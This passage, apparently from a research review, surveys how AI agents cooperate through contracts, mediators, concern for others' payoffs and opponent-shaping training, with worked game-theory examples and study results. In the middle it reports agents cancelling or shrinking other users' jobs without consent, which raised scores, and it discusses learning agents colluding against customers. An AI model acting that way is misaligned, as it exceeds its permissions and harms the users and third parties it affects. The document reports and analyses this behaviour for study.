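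The agents also have to learn what a contract is worth. Early in training they respond badly to every contract, so a proposer may abandon a good one too soon. Christoffersen and colleagues address this with Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA). In the first phase, which takes about nine tenths of training, the program imposes random contracts and the agents learn to play under each. In the second, it freezes that behaviour while the agents learn which contracts to propose and accept.

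MOCA was tested with two, four and eight agents in five games. In Cleanup, for example, a contract paid agents for each piece of waste they removed. In another game, an ambulance paid the cars in front to let it pass, because they lose by waiting and would otherwise have no reason to agree. In the three more complex games, MOCA almost always matched or beat a single controller trained to choose every agent's actions. It could beat the controller because the number of joint actions grows so quickly with the number of agents that the controller learned poorly.

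MOCA did worse than the single controller in a public goods game with more agents, where ordinary training with contracts worked better. In Harvest, a game about over-picking apples, two agents did best when they trained separately without contracts, since they had enough space to avoid competing. The largest limitation is that the researchers wrote the contract terms. For example, they decided that agents could be paid for cleaning, and the agents learned only the payment per piece of waste.

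### CoopEval's comparison of mechanisms

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of mechanism using six language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers prompted each model to maximise its own points and tested every combination of models in each game.

The games were a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a traveler's dilemma and a trust game. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each set a price from $2 to $5, and the seller with the lower price gains at the other's expense. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money while the other decides whether to share the returns.

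Under repetition, the same players met again and remembered earlier rounds. Under reputation, partners changed each round, but each player saw its partner's history. An extended version also showed the histories of that partner's previous partners. For mediators and contracts, each model proposed a design, all the models voted, and they played under the winning design. The table gives the average payoffs, with a scaled column where universal defection is 0 and full cooperation is 1.

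| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | All four, scaled | Scaled, after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 1.02 | 2.19 | 4.56 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 1.77 | 1.17 | 3.08 | 9.31 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | 1.41 | 1.09 | 2.12 | 8.00 | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, extended | 1.36 | 1.05 | 2.07 | 6.55 | 0.23 | – |
| Mediator | 1.83 | 1.24 | 4.00 | 8.83 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
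| Contract | 1.84 | 1.44 | 4.13 | 8.67 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| *Full cooperation* | *2* | *1.5* | *5* | *10* | *1* | |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, extended reputation, mediators and contracts can all support full cooperation in equilibrium, so we wouldn't predict from theory alone that their results would differ so much. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under all of them. Reputation was the weakest mechanism, and extending it with more history made it worse. Contracts did best overall, although repetition did better in the trust game.

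The last column shows what happens when models that earn more become more common. Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and simulated 1,000 steps of this selection. Without a mechanism, selection pushed out GPT-4o, the most cooperative model, and the average payoff fell. With repetition, mediators or contracts, the average payoff rose almost to the level of full cooperation. They had no comparable measure for reputation because partners kept changing. Selection changed how common each model was, but the models didn't learn, so the result is little evidence of what further training on individual payoff would do.

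Much of the difference between mediators and contracts came from weaker models. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even when a good mediator had won the vote. Contracts were easier to use because the models accepted the winning contract at high rates, and the best action was then usually obvious. One good proposal was often enough for the whole group. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection, whatever the other players did.

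Under contracts, the average payoff can be high even when the division is very unequal. In the public goods game, Qwen averaged 1.78 and Claude 0.85, whereas each player would have received 1.5 if everyone had cooperated and 1 if everyone had defected. Claude's results varied widely between runs, but its average fits the researchers' observation that Claude was sometimes too generous under contracts.

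### One agent for everyone

A more radical option is to replace the separate agents with one that serves all the users. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared such a coordinator with teams in which each user had their own agent. In some teams, the agents could message each other. The comparison used five models and 77 scenarios in which users shared a computing budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking.

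The coordinator usually did better than the team, even when the team could exchange messages. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator reached 64% of the best possible value in the computing task and the team reached 30%. In the code queue, the figures were 92% and 81%. At the clinic, the coordinator successfully handled 84% of urgent patients and the team 71%. With group orders and bookings, the coordinator fulfilled one user's specific request about twice as often as the teams.

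The failures had different causes. In the computing task, many agents in large teams did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. These runs usually scored higher than runs without interference, so a designer who looked only at the total score would reward this behaviour.

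In the group orders and bookings, agents often finalised the purchase before reading their messages. In at least 94% of the team runs that ended in a purchase, the user's request had reached the agent making it, but the agent had the request in view in only 47% to 67%. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with software that blocked the purchase until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of these reruns succeeded, compared with 46% of reruns without any change.

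With better rules, the teams could outperform the coordinator. At the clinic, the researchers told the agents not to turn urgent patients away, to act on information from other callers and to book before ending the call. The Opus 5 team's success rate rose to 95%, above the 84% of a coordinator without those instructions. In the computing task, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator when they were given a leader told to rank jobs by value. Part of the teams' problem was therefore unclear responsibility, which a designer can fix without giving every user's request to one agent.

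The coordinator in the experiment also had an easier job than an arbitrator usually has, because it could trust what users said about their deadlines and the consequences of missing them. If users learned that urgent requests got more of the budget, they would have the same reason to exaggerate that agents have when reporting their fallbacks.

### Whether a good protocol makes concern unnecessary

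Ivanov and colleagues make a version of the argument that training agents to care about each other may be pointless if selfish agents cooperate under the right rules. Like Garrido-Merchán, they object that blending the agents' rewards changes the game instead of solving it. A selfish agent can exploit one that gives up its own goals for the group. And a car company can choose a self-driving car's reward, but not the interests of the people who use the car.

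CoopEval supports this argument. The models had instructions to act selfishly, and in their written reasoning they mostly cited their own payoffs and equilibrium play, and almost never mentioned inequality. Yet they cooperated far more when they had a contract or mediator than when they didn't. Companies that can't inspect each other's training are much safer relying on a protocol that works with selfish agents than on a promise to train caring ones.

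But the protocol needs someone all the parties trust. CoopEval's mediators announced their plans in advance, and the software carried them out faithfully. In Ivanov and colleagues' method, the mediator's value network sees every agent's observations and rewards during training. A company using this method would give that information to whoever runs the mediator, perhaps a competitor. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that cryptography might replace the central operator, but they did not test this.

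Enforcement is another gap. Christoffersen and colleagues' agents can't break a contract, because the program changes their rewards automatically. Between real companies, somebody has to observe what each agent did and collect the payment. Without enforcement, an agreement may achieve much less, as happened in the climate simulations when regions could ignore their commitments. Concern for the other party can then give an agent some reason to keep a promise that nobody checks, and to do useful things the contract doesn't mention.

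Whoever designs the protocol also decides whose interests count. In the version of the traveler's dilemma used in CoopEval, the two players are sellers, and full cooperation means both charge the highest price. Contracts raised their average payoff from $2.19 to $4.13, but customers have no payoff in the game and no vote on the contract. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could support this kind of collusion. The sellers have no reason to propose a contract that protects customers unless they care about those customers or an outside authority requires it.

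## Predicting the equilibria when agents care about others

A small amount of concern for others often doesn't change what agents do, and a designer can calculate before training how much concern would. Consider a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other agent does, an agent that cooperates instead of defecting gets 1 point less, and the other gets 2 more. With a concern weight of w, cooperating therefore changes the agent's total utility by 2w − 1, so the agent always does best to cooperate if w is above one half and to defect if w is below it.

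An agent with a weight of 0.4 thus ends up in the same equilibrium as a selfish one. It gains only 0.2 from defecting, while the selfish agent gains 1, so policy-gradient training pushes it toward defection more slowly. A designer who stops training early might mistake this slower learning for cooperation.

### Working out the threshold

When an agent chooses between two actions, the threshold is what it gives up divided by what the others gain. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) expresses this as the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep, giving the rest to the others, and still be better off cooperating. In the example above, that share is two thirds, and it stays the same if the agents play the game a fixed number of times.

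*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) extends the measure to games with many steps. In one game, a shared pool multiplies contributions by a larger factor up to a limit than beyond it, so cooperation increases in stages as agents give more weight to others' payoffs. Suppose four agents share the pool equally and the factors are 3 and 2. Up to the limit, an agent loses 0.25 points for each point it contributes and the others gain 2.25 in total, so a weight of 1/9 is enough. Beyond the limit, the agent loses 0.5 and the others gain 1.5, so the weight must be 1/3.

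Many games have two thresholds because what an agent gives up by cooperating depends on what the other agent does. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, derives both for any prisoner's dilemma. In Garrido-Merchán's version, where the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that cooperates with a defector loses 1 point and gives the other agent 4, so the threshold is 1/4. An agent that cooperates with a cooperator loses 2 and gives 3, so the threshold is 2/3. Two agents with a weight of 0.5 would each cooperate with a defector but defect against a cooperator. In the equilibria without randomisation, one agent therefore defects and gets 5, while the other cooperates and gets 0. Their total is higher than the 2 points from mutual defection, but the cooperator would have got 1 point if both had been selfish.

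These thresholds apply to an agent's own weight. Hashidate's first result applies them to the opponent's weight, which can't be right, since a selfish agent defects no matter how much its opponent cares.

People's behaviour is at least consistent with the thresholds. In an experiment that Hashidate cites, Gary Charness and colleagues raised the payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and kept the other payoffs fixed at 7 for a lone defector, 2 for each mutual defector and 1 for a lone cooperator. The weight a player must put on the other's payoff to cooperate with a cooperator fell from 2 to 0.2. The cooperation rate rose from 23% to 60%, whereas purely selfish players would have defected throughout.

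In the concert game, Bach gives the first agent a utility of 4 and the second a utility of 1, while Stravinsky gives each agent 2. A selfish first agent therefore prefers Bach. If the second agent adds the first agent's utility to its own with weight w, its total utility is 1 + 4w from Bach and 2 + 2w from Stravinsky, so it also prefers Bach when w is above one half.

But agents that choose separately still have to coordinate. If both expect Stravinsky, an agent that switches alone leaves both with nothing, so Stravinsky remains an equilibrium even when both prefer Bach. Concern only makes the second agent more willing to choose Bach. A selfish second agent chooses Bach if it thinks the first will do so with a probability above 67%, while one that puts a weight of 0.75 on the first agent's payoff needs only 47%. Spite makes the second agent less willing, and below a weight of −0.25 it would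 rather have no concert than let the first enjoy Bach, so Bach stops being an equilibrium.

When two agents divide 100 points by making simultaneous demands, even a tiny weight on the other's payoff can change the equilibria. If both demand everything, they get nothing, and this is an equilibrium for selfish agents because neither gains by lowering its demand. It is not an equilibrium for agents with any positive weight, because either would drop its demand to zero so that the other could have the points. Every full division remains an equilibrium for weights between 0 and 1, so concern for the other agent doesn't determine the split.

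### Why more concern can make outcomes worse

Suppose two delivery agents use two roads, and each road takes one minute per agent using it. Agent 1's short route is the north road, and its long route is the south road plus a private 1.5-minute detour. Agent 2's short route is the south road, and its long route is the north road plus its own 1.5-minute detour. Each agent needs 1 minute if both take their short routes and 2.5 minutes if both take their long routes.

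Selfish agents leave the long routes. Agent 1 saves half a minute by switching to the north road, although this delays agent 2 by a minute. Agent 2 then switches to the south road, and they each take 1 minute. But if both agents have concern weights above one half, neither switches first, because the delay to the other outweighs its own saving. They can stay on the long routes indefinitely, taking 5 minutes in total instead of 2.

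The standard measure of this loss is the price of anarchy, the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. For games with payoffs instead of costs, it is the highest possible total payoff divided by the total payoff in the worst equilibrium. These totals leave out the agents' concern for each other. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) compares bounds on the price of anarchy for several classes of games. The table shows these bounds when all agents have the same concern weight.

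| Games and equilibria | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear congestion, worst equilibrium | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Linear congestion, best equilibrium | 2 | 1.33 | 1 |
| Cost sharing by n agents, worst equilibrium | n | 2n | no limit |
| Valid utility, worst equilibrium | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Congestion with one resource each, worst equilibrium | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |

In a linear congestion game, as on the two roads, the delay on each resource rises in proportion to the number of agents using it. The total delay in the worst equilibrium is at most (5 + 4w)/(2 + w) times the lowest possible total, where w is the weight each agent gives to the others' delays. The two-road example reaches the bound's maximum of 3 when w is 1 and the detours take 2 minutes.

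In a cost-sharing game, the users of a resource split a fixed bill. Suppose every agent is using an expensive resource when a cheap one is available. An agent with a weight of 1 cares only about the total cost. If it alone switches, the others still pay the full bill for the expensive resource, and its switch adds the bill for the cheap one to the total. The agent therefore stays with the expensive resource, however much the group would save by switching together.

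Chen and colleagues explain the pattern by noting that more outcomes become stable, because an agent that cares about everyone its move would affect has more reasons not to move. Some of these outcomes are bad, so the worst equilibrium can get worse. Others are good, which helps explain why the bound on the best equilibrium in congestion games falls. The bound on the worst equilibrium also falls if each agent chooses one resource from the same list, but only if they don't randomise. If they do, the ratio can come close to 2 at any weight.

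Valid utility games behave differently. In these games, agents choose resources, and the group's total value depends on all the resources chosen, with diminishing returns. One example is companies deciding where to open shops. Each agent's payoff must be at least what its participation adds to the total, and the concern weight applies to the group's total value.

Rahn and Schäfer (2013), in *Bounding the Inefficiency of Altruism Through Social Contribution Games*, explain the difference using games in which each agent receives exactly what it adds to the total, or bears exactly the cost it causes. Caring about others doesn't change behaviour in these games, because any action that changes the total already changes the agent's own payoff by the same amount. Replacing each payoff in a valid utility game with the agent's exact contribution gives another valid utility game with the same bound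 of 2, and they prove that this bound also applies to the altruistic version of the original game. Charging drivers for all the delay they cause, by contrast, produces a game with a worse bound than ordinary congestion, so the same argument doesn't rule out altruism doing harm.

That worse bound is 17/3, or about 5.7, and congestion games can reach it when agents care about some others but not all. In Rahn and Schäfer's worst case, each agent cares about the agents it would delay by switching routes, but not about those it would relieve by leaving its current route. A company that trained its agents to care only about each other could accidentally create this pattern.

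Mixing altruists with selfish agents doesn't always help either. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, study traffic in which each driver alone has a negligible effect. They prove that adding altruists reduces congestion if all drivers can use every route and the network consists of roads joined end to end or side by side. Braess's paradox, in which an extra road slows everyone down, can't occur in any part of such a network.

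According to *Bridging the Gap Between Central and Local Decision-Making* (2024), training every agent on the group's total cost doesn't give the best worst-case guarantee in linear congestion games. The best possible individual objective lowers the bound to about 2.01, compared with 2.5 for selfish agents and 3 for fully altruistic ones, but the designer would need to build a reward for that class of games. These bounds describe worst cases, so a typical network may do much better.

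### Private information and private concern

Agents can also miss trades that would benefit both sides even when they care about each other. In *Trade among moral agents with information asymmetries*, Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025) studies a seller that names a price while the buyer names the most it will pay. They trade at the seller's price if it is within the buyer's limit. Each agent is equally likely to be the buyer or the seller, and both put the same weight, between 0 and 1, on the other's material payoff.

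Suppose the item costs the seller 40 and is worth 100 to the buyer, and both know this. There can still be an equilibrium in which they don't trade, because the buyer will pay nothing and the seller asks for far more than 100. The seller can then make the trade happen only by giving the item away, which costs it 40 and benefits the buyer by 100. It does so if the weight it puts on the buyer's payoff is above 0.4. In general, the threshold is the seller's cost divided by the buyer's value.

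Suppose half the buyers value the item at 100 and half at 60, and the seller can't tell which is which. With a weight of 0.5, there is an equilibrium in which the seller charges 100 and the low-value buyers would pay at most 50. Cutting the price to 50 would raise the seller's utility by 15 if it met a low-value buyer, with 10 from profit and 5 from half of the buyer's gain. With a high-value buyer, the cut would lower its utility by 25, because it would lose 50 in revenue and count only half of the buyer's saving. Since both types are equally likely, the seller keeps the price at 100 and misses half of the worthwhile trades.

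Rivero-Wildemauwe concludes that equilibria like this exist at every weight below 1. That is true in this example but seems too general. If only one buyer in ten had the high value, a seller with a weight above about 0.79 would do better by giving the item to everyone.

When the seller knows the quality and the buyer doesn't, concern for each other can make a new equilibrium possible. Suppose a good item costs the seller 40 and is worth 100 to the buyer, while a bad one costs 20 and is worth 10, so selling it wastes 10. Selfish agents can't trade only the good items, because any price that covers the cost of a good item also makes it profitable to sell a bad one. Agents can do so if they give each other's payoffs a weight above 2/9. At a weight of 0.25 and a price of 22, the seller of a good item loses 18 but counts the buyer's gain of 78 as worth 19.5, so it sells. The seller of a bad item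 would make 2 but counts the buyer's loss of 12 as a loss of 3, so it doesn't sell.

The trade is efficient, but a principal that cares only about money would lose 18 on every sale. The designer also can't count on getting this equilibrium. If half the items are good, then at every weight below 1 there is another equilibrium in which the bad items also sell.

The kind of morality that Alger and Weibull studied works better here. Agents with this morality give weight to what would happen if the other agent used the same strategy. If every trade is worthwhile, even a slight weight is enough for them to always reach full trade. This result depends on each agent choosing how it would act as buyer and as seller before it learns its role.

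Agents may also not know how much the others care. Hashidate assumes that two agents play a prisoner's dilemma once and that each knows only the weight it puts on the other's payoff, which can't be negative. In one example, mutual cooperation gives each agent 1 and mutual defection gives 0, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator loses 2. An agent needs a weight of at least 1 to cooperate if it is sure the other will defect, but only 1/3 if it is sure the other will cooperate. If weights are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the agents all defect if they expect defection and all cooperate if they expect cooperation.

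The bad equilibrium in this example is fragile, though. If each agent thinks there is a 1% chance that the other will cooperate, about 1.5% of agents will cooperate. If agents keep revising their expectations to match the actual rate, cooperation grows until everyone cooperates.

Hashidate also considers agents that doubt their own beliefs and guard against being wrong. In another example, there is a 64% probability that the opponent's weight is high enough to favour cooperation. An agent whose confidence in that figure is below about 10.3 acts as though the probability were below 50%. This threshold is proportional to the size of the payoffs. The calculation leaves out how the opponent responds, which Hashidate describes as an approximation.

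### Which equilibrium learning reaches

When a game has several equilibria, the outcome depends partly on how the agents learn. Suppose both agents in the concert game start by choosing each concert half the time, and each adjusts its probability of choosing Bach in proportion to how much that would raise its expected payoff. If they are selfish and have equal learning rates, they end up at Bach, because the first agent has more at stake and adjusts faster. If the second agent's learning rate is more than twice the first's, they end up at Stravinsky. Multiplying the second agent's rewards by ten has the same effect, so an arbitrary choice of reward scale can decide which concert they attend. If the second agent's concern weight is above one half, both agents move toward Bach from the start and their learning rates no longer matter.

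*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, October 2026) studies selfish gradient learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma equivalent to the one with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Each agent learns its probability of cooperating after the other cooperates and its probability of cooperating after the other defects. The first probability minus the second is the agent's reciprocity. An agent loses 1 point by cooperating and gains up to 2 through the other's later cooperation, so cooperating increases its total payoff if the other's reciprocity is above one half.

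In a simulation of 2,500 agents that all updated at once, every agent ended up defecting when they had the same learning rate. When the rates varied widely, the population moved toward a strategy that nearly always returns cooperation and forgives about half of all defections. Most agents became less willing to cooperate early in training, but the slow learners still reciprocated enough to make cooperation advantageous again later.

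This doesn't mean that two negotiating agents with different learning rates will learn to cooperate. Random noise in the updates also led a large population to cooperate, but an isolated pair with noisy updates still defected. The simulated agents knew their exact gradients against the whole population, whereas trained networks have to estimate theirs. The study doesn't cover bargaining.

Wolfe and Plotkin's agents don't care about each other, but adding a concern weight w to their payoff formula lowers the reciprocity needed to make cooperation worthwhile to (1 − 2w)/(2 − w). With a weight of 0.25, cooperation is worthwhile if the other agent's reciprocity is above 0.29 instead of 0.5. A weight too small to change what agents do in a single round could therefore still affect what they learn over many rounds.

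Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (November 2026), in *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, study a variant of tabular Q-learning, in which each agent keeps a table estimating how valuable each action is in each situation. Their agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and remember only whether both cooperated in the previous round. For a middle range of discount factors, there are two equilibria. Apart from occasional random actions, the agents always defect in one, and in the other they cooperate after mutual cooperation and defect otherwise.

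If the agents switch immediately to whatever they have just learned is best, they reach the cooperative equilibrium with probability 1/4. If they adjust their tables gradually, the equilibria stay the same, but this probability can be anywhere from 1/16 to 3/4. For example, suppose one agent always defects and the other cooperates only after mutual cooperation. Each would do better by copying the other. With small updates, the agent that has more to gain from switching tends to switch first, and this determines which equilibrium they reach. Slow learning therefore doesn't favour cooperation in general. When defection is the only equilibrium, the agents always reach it. Martucci and colleagues don't study bargaining or concern for others.

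In *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, October 2026), agents follow a third rule, which relies on beliefs about the others' strategies instead of gradients or Q-learning. Each agent plays a nearly best response to its beliefs, tests them against what it observes and replaces them if they fail. It also occasionally replaces beliefs that pass, but less often when it expects a high payoff, so the agent with the lowest payoff is the most likely to disturb an equilibrium. As errors and exploration become rare, the agents spend almost all their time in approximate equilibria that maximize the lowest payoff.

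*Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (2025) introduced this approach for games whose state doesn't change. It notes that earlier results on selecting efficient equilibria often needed strong assumptions, such as having only two players. Wang and Wu extend the approach to games that unfold over time and to noisy observations.

In the concert game without memory of earlier rounds, this rule would select Stravinsky for selfish agents, because the lowest payoff is 2 there and 1 at Bach. If the second agent's concern weight is above one quarter, its total utility from Bach is more than 2, so the rule selects Bach, although the second agent itself doesn't prefer Bach until its weight reaches one half. Like the egalitarian solution, the rule depends on the scale of each agent's rewards.

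Wang and Wu apply their rule to firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce. If the firms are patient, remember enough and observe each other accurately, then with suitable learning settings every firm earns more than the least profitable firm would under ordinary competition. Identical firms can come arbitrarily close to monopoly profits. The agents learn to collude even though they never aim for joint profit. The study doesn't model bargaining, but it cites earlier work that connects a similar learning process to bargaining solutions in two-player repeated games.

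Results on bargaining itself come from Q-learning. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes two studies of the ultimatum game, one with a single pair of agents and one with many on a grid. In both, the agents generally reached fairer splits when they gave more weight to past experience and future rewards. This is some evidence that learning settings can affect how agents divide a fixed sum, but it doesn't show that policy-gradient agents would respond the same way.

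## Training the agents to negotiate

A designer can train negotiating agents on three kinds of objective. The simplest is each agent's own reward. The second is the sum of all the agents' rewards, which is equivalent to a concern weight of 1. The third is opponent shaping, in which each agent learns from its own reward, but its updates also account for how its actions change what the other agent learns to do.

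An agent trained on summed rewards helps any partner, including one that gives nothing back. Opponent shaping can produce agents that help only partners that help them.

### Two studies from 2018

In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) had two agents divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent knew only its own value for each kind of item, from 0 to 10. They took turns proposing a split or accepting the other's latest proposal, and both got nothing if they ran out of turns. A fixed limit would have favoured whoever made the last offer, so the researchers drew the limit at random from 4 to 10 turns.

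The agents could communicate by showing each other their proposals, which were binding, or by sending non-binding strings of up to six arbitrary symbols, which game theorists call cheap talk. When proposals were hidden, an agent had to accept or refuse a division it couldn't see. The table gives the agents' joint reward as a share of the largest possible, averaged over 20 training runs.

| Training reward | No communication | Symbols only | Proposals only | Both |
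|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Summed rewards | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

Selfish agents learned to haggle when they could see each other's proposals. The first agent's final reward was on average 0.24 below the value of its opening proposal, so it asked high and then conceded. The symbols did not help them. The agents mostly repeated a single symbol, and one or the other ended up with everything.

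Agents trained on summed rewards gave the symbols a meaning. The second agent used them to report its values, and the first worked out the division. In one game, the only strawberry was worth 9 to the first agent and 10 to the second. The first agent claimed it at first but gave it up after the second agent's message, which raised their combined reward from 72 to 73. A classifier that saw only the messages and the item pool could recover 81% of the second agent's values, compared with 20% by chance, but only 26% of the first agent's.

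Changing the reward mattered more than adding messages, though. With no communication, switching from own to summed rewards raised the joint share from 0.77 to 0.95, and messages added only another 0.04. When both agents are rewarded for the sum, one of them can take every item that has any value to it, and the total will usually be high.

Cao and colleagues also trained one agent with a community of ten, some selfish and some prosocial. A selfish agent that could identify its partners by name tag got at least 95% of the pool's total value from prosocial partners. Without name tags, it got between 76% and 100%.

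In *Prosocial or Selfish?* (2018), Sunder, Vig and colleagues trained agents to agree on which of six clauses to put in a contract. Each clause was either good or bad for each side, and a side's good clauses were worth 12 points in total and its bad ones −12. A neural network chose how many clauses of the other side's offer to change, and a fixed rule then made the changes that raised the agent's score most. If the agents hadn't agreed after 30 offers, each received a reward of −0.5.

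The selfish agents were trained with their own score as the reward. The agents that Sunder and colleagues call prosocial also received their own score, but only if the deal was Pareto-optimal and left both sides with a positive score. For any other deal they got −0.5. This gives a prosocial agent a reason to avoid waste and to leave the other side something, but no reason to be generous. The reward isn't a concern weight, because the agent gains nothing by raising the other side's score from 1 point to 6.

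On a scale where 12 points equals 1, two prosocial agents that had trained together scored 0.65 and 0.66, and they agreed in 96% of talks. Two selfish agents scored 0.54 and 0.69 and agreed in 88%. In a mixed pair, the selfish agent scored 0.73 and the prosocial one 0.55. Selfish agents also outscored every prosocial agent they hadn't trained with.

But agents that outscore their partners don't necessarily score higher than other agents do. The toughest opponent was a selfish agent that had trained against another selfish agent. Prosocial agents that hadn't trained with it scored 0.44 and 0.50 against it, while a selfish one scored only 0.42 because 41% of their negotiations ended without a deal. In games with 38 human players, the two selfish agents scored 0.58 and 0.61, only slightly more than the prosocial agents' 0.57 and 0.58. The difference was larger for the people, who scored about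 0.6 against prosocial agents and about 0.4 against selfish ones.

Sunder and colleagues then trained another agent to choose, at each turn, which of the four existing agents' offers to make. It learned to open selfishly and become more generous later against every opponent, whether generous or selfish. Agents can learn from their own reward alone to treat partners differently to some extent, if they train with partners that reciprocate. In *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, 2020), agents trained this way exploited opponents that conceded on a fixed schedule but cooperated with opponents that matched their concessions.

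### Own and summed rewards in Trust-and-Split

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, compared all three objectives in a game called Trust-and-Split. Two agents divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each agent gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, always different from the other's. A coin is worth 10 to the agent with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each agent sends one message, then both claim a number of coins at the same time. They see each other's hands and claims before the next round.

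If the claims add up to ten coins or fewer, each agent gets what it claimed. If they add up to more, the program divides the coins in proportion to the claims. With q coins and claims of a and b, the first agent gets

q·a / max(q, a + b)

In the 100-point split, claims of 70 and 50 would give the agents 58.3 and 41.7 points under the proportional rule, but nothing under the simultaneous-demand rule. The proportional rule helps training because every round has a result to learn from, but it removes the threat of refusal. Claiming more always gets an agent a larger share, so two agents with concern weights below 1 would each claim all 100 points and get 50.

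In Trust-and-Split, it is wasteful for both agents to claim every coin. Each then gets five coins, which are worth 50 to the winner of the hand and 5 to the loser. Since each agent wins half the time, both average 27.5 per round. If the loser claims nothing, the winner gets all the coins, worth 100, and both agents average 50 per round.

Agents trained on their own reward learned to be wasteful. Qwen, Llama and Gemma models all ended up with the greedy payoff, although the Qwen models briefly did better earlier in training. They reported their hands honestly but then claimed every coin.

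Qwen agents trained on summed rewards averaged 49.9 with each other. Against greedy agents, which were trained only on their own reward, they averaged 17.5 while the greedy agents averaged 50.6. Giving up the coins when they had a losing hand explains only part of their low score, because an agent that claimed nothing when it lost and everything when it won would still average 25 against a greedy partner. The agents trained on summed rewards must also have claimed too little with some of their winning hands.

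A smaller concern weight wouldn't have protected the agents from greedy partners. When an agent has a losing hand, giving up a coin lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the other agent's by 10, so within a single round the gift is worthwhile at any weight above 0.1. An agent with a weight of 0.2 would make the same gifts to a greedy partner as an agent with a weight of 1.

Summed rewards also become harder to learn from as the group grows. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) simulates companies and investors that decide how much to spend on reducing climate risk. With more than two companies and two investors, agents trained on summed rewards no longer found the best joint policy, while agents trained with opponent shaping still found it in groups of up to ten. The researchers suspect that an agent in a large group has trouble telling how its own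 action affected the sum, because the sum also depends on the other agents' actions and on chance.

### How Advantage Alignment works

The earliest opponent-shaping algorithm, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA, 2018), has an agent simulate the other agent's next learning step and change its own behaviour to influence that step. The computation required grows with the square of the number of parameters, so LOLA is impractical for language models.

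Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a method that needs less computation. They assume that the other agent is learning to increase its own reward, and that the more reward it expects from an action, the more often it chooses that action. An agent can then influence the other's choices by changing what those choices lead to. For instance, if it responds to large claims by making large claims itself, the other agent gets less reward from making them.

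In a policy gradient, an action's advantage is how much better the result was than expected. Advantage Alignment replaces agent 1's advantage at turn t with

A₁(t) + β·γ·A₂(t)·S(t)

where S(t) is the sum of γ^(t−k)·A₁(k) over all earlier turns k.

- A₁(t) is agent 1's own advantage, which an ordinary policy gradient would use alone.
- A₂(t) is the other agent's advantage at the same turn.
- S(t) adds up agent 1's own earlier advantages. It is positive if the game has recently gone better than expected for agent 1 and negative if it has gone worse.
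- γ is a discount factor that makes recent turns count more.
- β sets the strength of the added term. At β = 0, the agent simply learns from its own reward.

Suppose β is 1 and γ is 0.9. On the second turn, agent 1 makes a concession that leaves it 1 worse off than expected and the other agent 5 better off. If agent 1's first turn went 2 better than expected, S is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and the adjusted advantage is −1 + 0.9 × 5 × 1.8 = 7.1, so training makes the concession more likely. If the first turn went 2 worse than expected, the adjusted advantage is −9.1, and training makes the concession less likely.

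The factor β·γ·S(t) behaves like a concern weight that changes with the agent's recent experience. In the example, it is 1.62 after a good first turn and −1.62 after a bad one. An agent trained this way learns to help its partner when their dealings have gone well and to hurt it when they have gone badly. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Duque and colleagues' agents learned something close to tit-for-tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

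Duque and colleagues prove that Advantage Alignment's added term averages zero at any equilibrium of the original game, so the method doesn't push agents away from one. This avoids Garrido-Merchán's objection to summed rewards, which is that they replace the game with a different one. But the method doesn't push agents away from bad equilibria either, such as when two agents always claim every coin.

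Agents therefore have to start learning to cooperate before they settle into greedy policies. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* offers one explanation of how they do. Early in training, an agent improves faster than the value network's reward predictions, so it keeps earning more than predicted. S(t) is then positive on average, and the update resembles training on summed rewards until the predictions catch up.

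That can't explain cooperation in Trust-and-Split, because Piche and colleagues didn't use a value network. They ran groups of games with the same random events and compared each game's return with the average return of the others in its group. These advantages average exactly zero within a group, so S(t) has no built-in bias toward cooperation.

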